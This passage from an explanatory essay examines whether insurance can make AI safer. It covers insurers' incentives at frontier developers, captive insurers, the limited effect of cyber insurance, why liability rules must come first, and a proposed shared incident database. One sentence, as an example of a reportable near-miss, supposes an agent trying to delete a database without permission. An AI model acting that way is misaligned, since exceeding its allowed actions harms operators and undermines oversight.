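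Trout sees much more potential for insurers to improve safety at frontier developers. These companies are racing for a huge market, competitors benefit from any safety research they publish, and one disaster could damage them all. The developer most willing to press ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with billions at stake would have reason to study rare catastrophes that a developer might prefer to ignore.

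Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can judge such risks with little data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly the right order of magnitude. This is one case, and a good estimate doesn't by itself prevent an accident.

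Trout does not expect insurance to improve safety at frontier developers without government action. Trout prefers a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, designed to create a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The policy would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives. A captive is unlikely to make its parent slow down, and the parent still bears the loss.

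None of these conditions is met today. Frontier developers don't have to insure against catastrophes and have no mutual insurer. The policies linked to AIUC-1 cover mostly routine product failures, which is where Trout's framework predicts insurance will reduce harm least.

### Why a successful market might not be a safer one

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, are more optimistic about AI insurance, but their optimism is about whether insurers can cover AI liability, not whether insurers' requirements make AI safer. Their essay *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which CSIS dates to May 2026, predicts that worries about coverage will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, and the professors expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did.

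They value the American cyber insurance market alone at $16.6 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives about $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one figure must be wrong or measure something else. By either figure, cyber insurance is a large business, which supports their prediction that a market for AI cover will form.

This market will not necessarily make AI safer. Cyber insurance grew large but, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, did little for security. An insurer can stay profitable by charging the right average price, excluding the worst risks and keeping coverage limits low, even if none of its clients becomes more careful. Abraham and Schwarcz discussed the limits of insurers as regulators in a 2022 article, which Trout cites for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance.

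CSIS accepts the sceptics' account of cyber insurance but is more hopeful about AI insurance. It argues that cyber insurers failed as regulators because they couldn't verify their clients' security and never systematically pooled their data, and that AI insurers could avoid both problems. That is plausible, but the benefit then depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

### Why liability has to come first

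If the law doesn't make a company pay for a harm, its liability insurer has no financial reason to prevent that harm.

If only a quarter of the harm from the deployer's chatbot led to successful claims, the insurer would expect to pay $25,000 a year instead of $100,000. Better checks would reduce that to $5,000, but they cost $50,000 and would save only $20,000 in claims. Even an insurer that tested the chatbot and priced its risk perfectly would have no reason to recommend the checks, although they would prevent $80,000 of harm.

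Requiring the deployer to buy insurance would not solve this. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that premiums no longer reflect the risk if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause. The working group had suggested encouraging insurance to make companies bear the costs of harm. Weil and Arnold wanted it to recommend clear liability rules first, especially for harm to people who never used the product.

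Where liability depends on proving fault, insurers may also get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. If $5,000 of legal work halved the successful claims against the chatbot deployer, the insurer would save $12,500 while customers suffered as much harm as before. Similarly, in cyber insurance, according to Trout, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written record could later help to prove negligence. This made it harder for the company to learn how the attack had succeeded.

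Trout favours liability without proof of fault for some AI catastrophes. The precedent is workplace accidents. After American laws in the 1910s clearly made employers responsible for them, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery contributed to that fall, so it can't all be credited to insurers.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that making companies strictly liable could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so harm the people the rule is meant to protect. This objection seems strongest for common, minor harms, where legal and administrative costs could exceed the compensation, and weaker for catastrophes, where victims may have no other source of compensation.

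### What a shared incident database would add

Insurers can't reward the right safeguards until they know which ones work, and a single insurer would learn this very slowly. Suppose it has 1,000 policyholders, and half of them require human approval before an agent takes a sensitive action. If approval cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer can expect about five claims a year from the group without approval and two or three from the group with it, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse.

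If twenty such insurers pooled their records, they would expect about 100 claims compared with 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. One insurer would need 20 years to collect as much data. By then the results would be too old to be useful, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months.

The report recommends that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their own clients' records. It would list the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the cause, and technical evidence such as logs. It would also need to record which safeguards were running at the time. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers often lacked that information even for their own claims, because lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to write it down.

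Judging whether a safeguard works requires knowing how many agents are used with and without it, as well as how many incidents occur. Suppose a database showed 40 incidents at companies that required human approval and 60 at companies that didn't. If 80% of companies required approval, the incident rate without it would be six times as high, although the number of incidents would be only 1.5 times as high. Pooled claims could provide this comparison, unlike public reports of failures, because insurers know how many policyholders they have and could ask each one about its safeguards.

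Insurers have often preferred to keep claims and incident data to themselves, because an insurer that understands a new risk better than its rivals can price it better. American insurers can legally pool claims data, so competition law isn't the main obstacle to sharing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that an advantage from private data won't last long when the technology changes so quickly. AI incident data are also less sensitive than cyber data, because knowing an agent's hallucination rate doesn't help a criminal break in.

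Both the report and CSIS propose a voluntary database at NIST, the American standards agency, for incidents that never become claims. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It removes names from reports and gives people who file them limited protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year. An AI version could collect near-misses, such as when an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission.

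Voluntary reports would probably miss the worst cases, because a company facing a large lawsuit has a strong incentive not to report what happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. It therefore recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. CSIS and Schwarcz and Wolff recommend the same. The US Congress did not pass a similar law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California's first breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on the hope that insurers would collect the data themselves.
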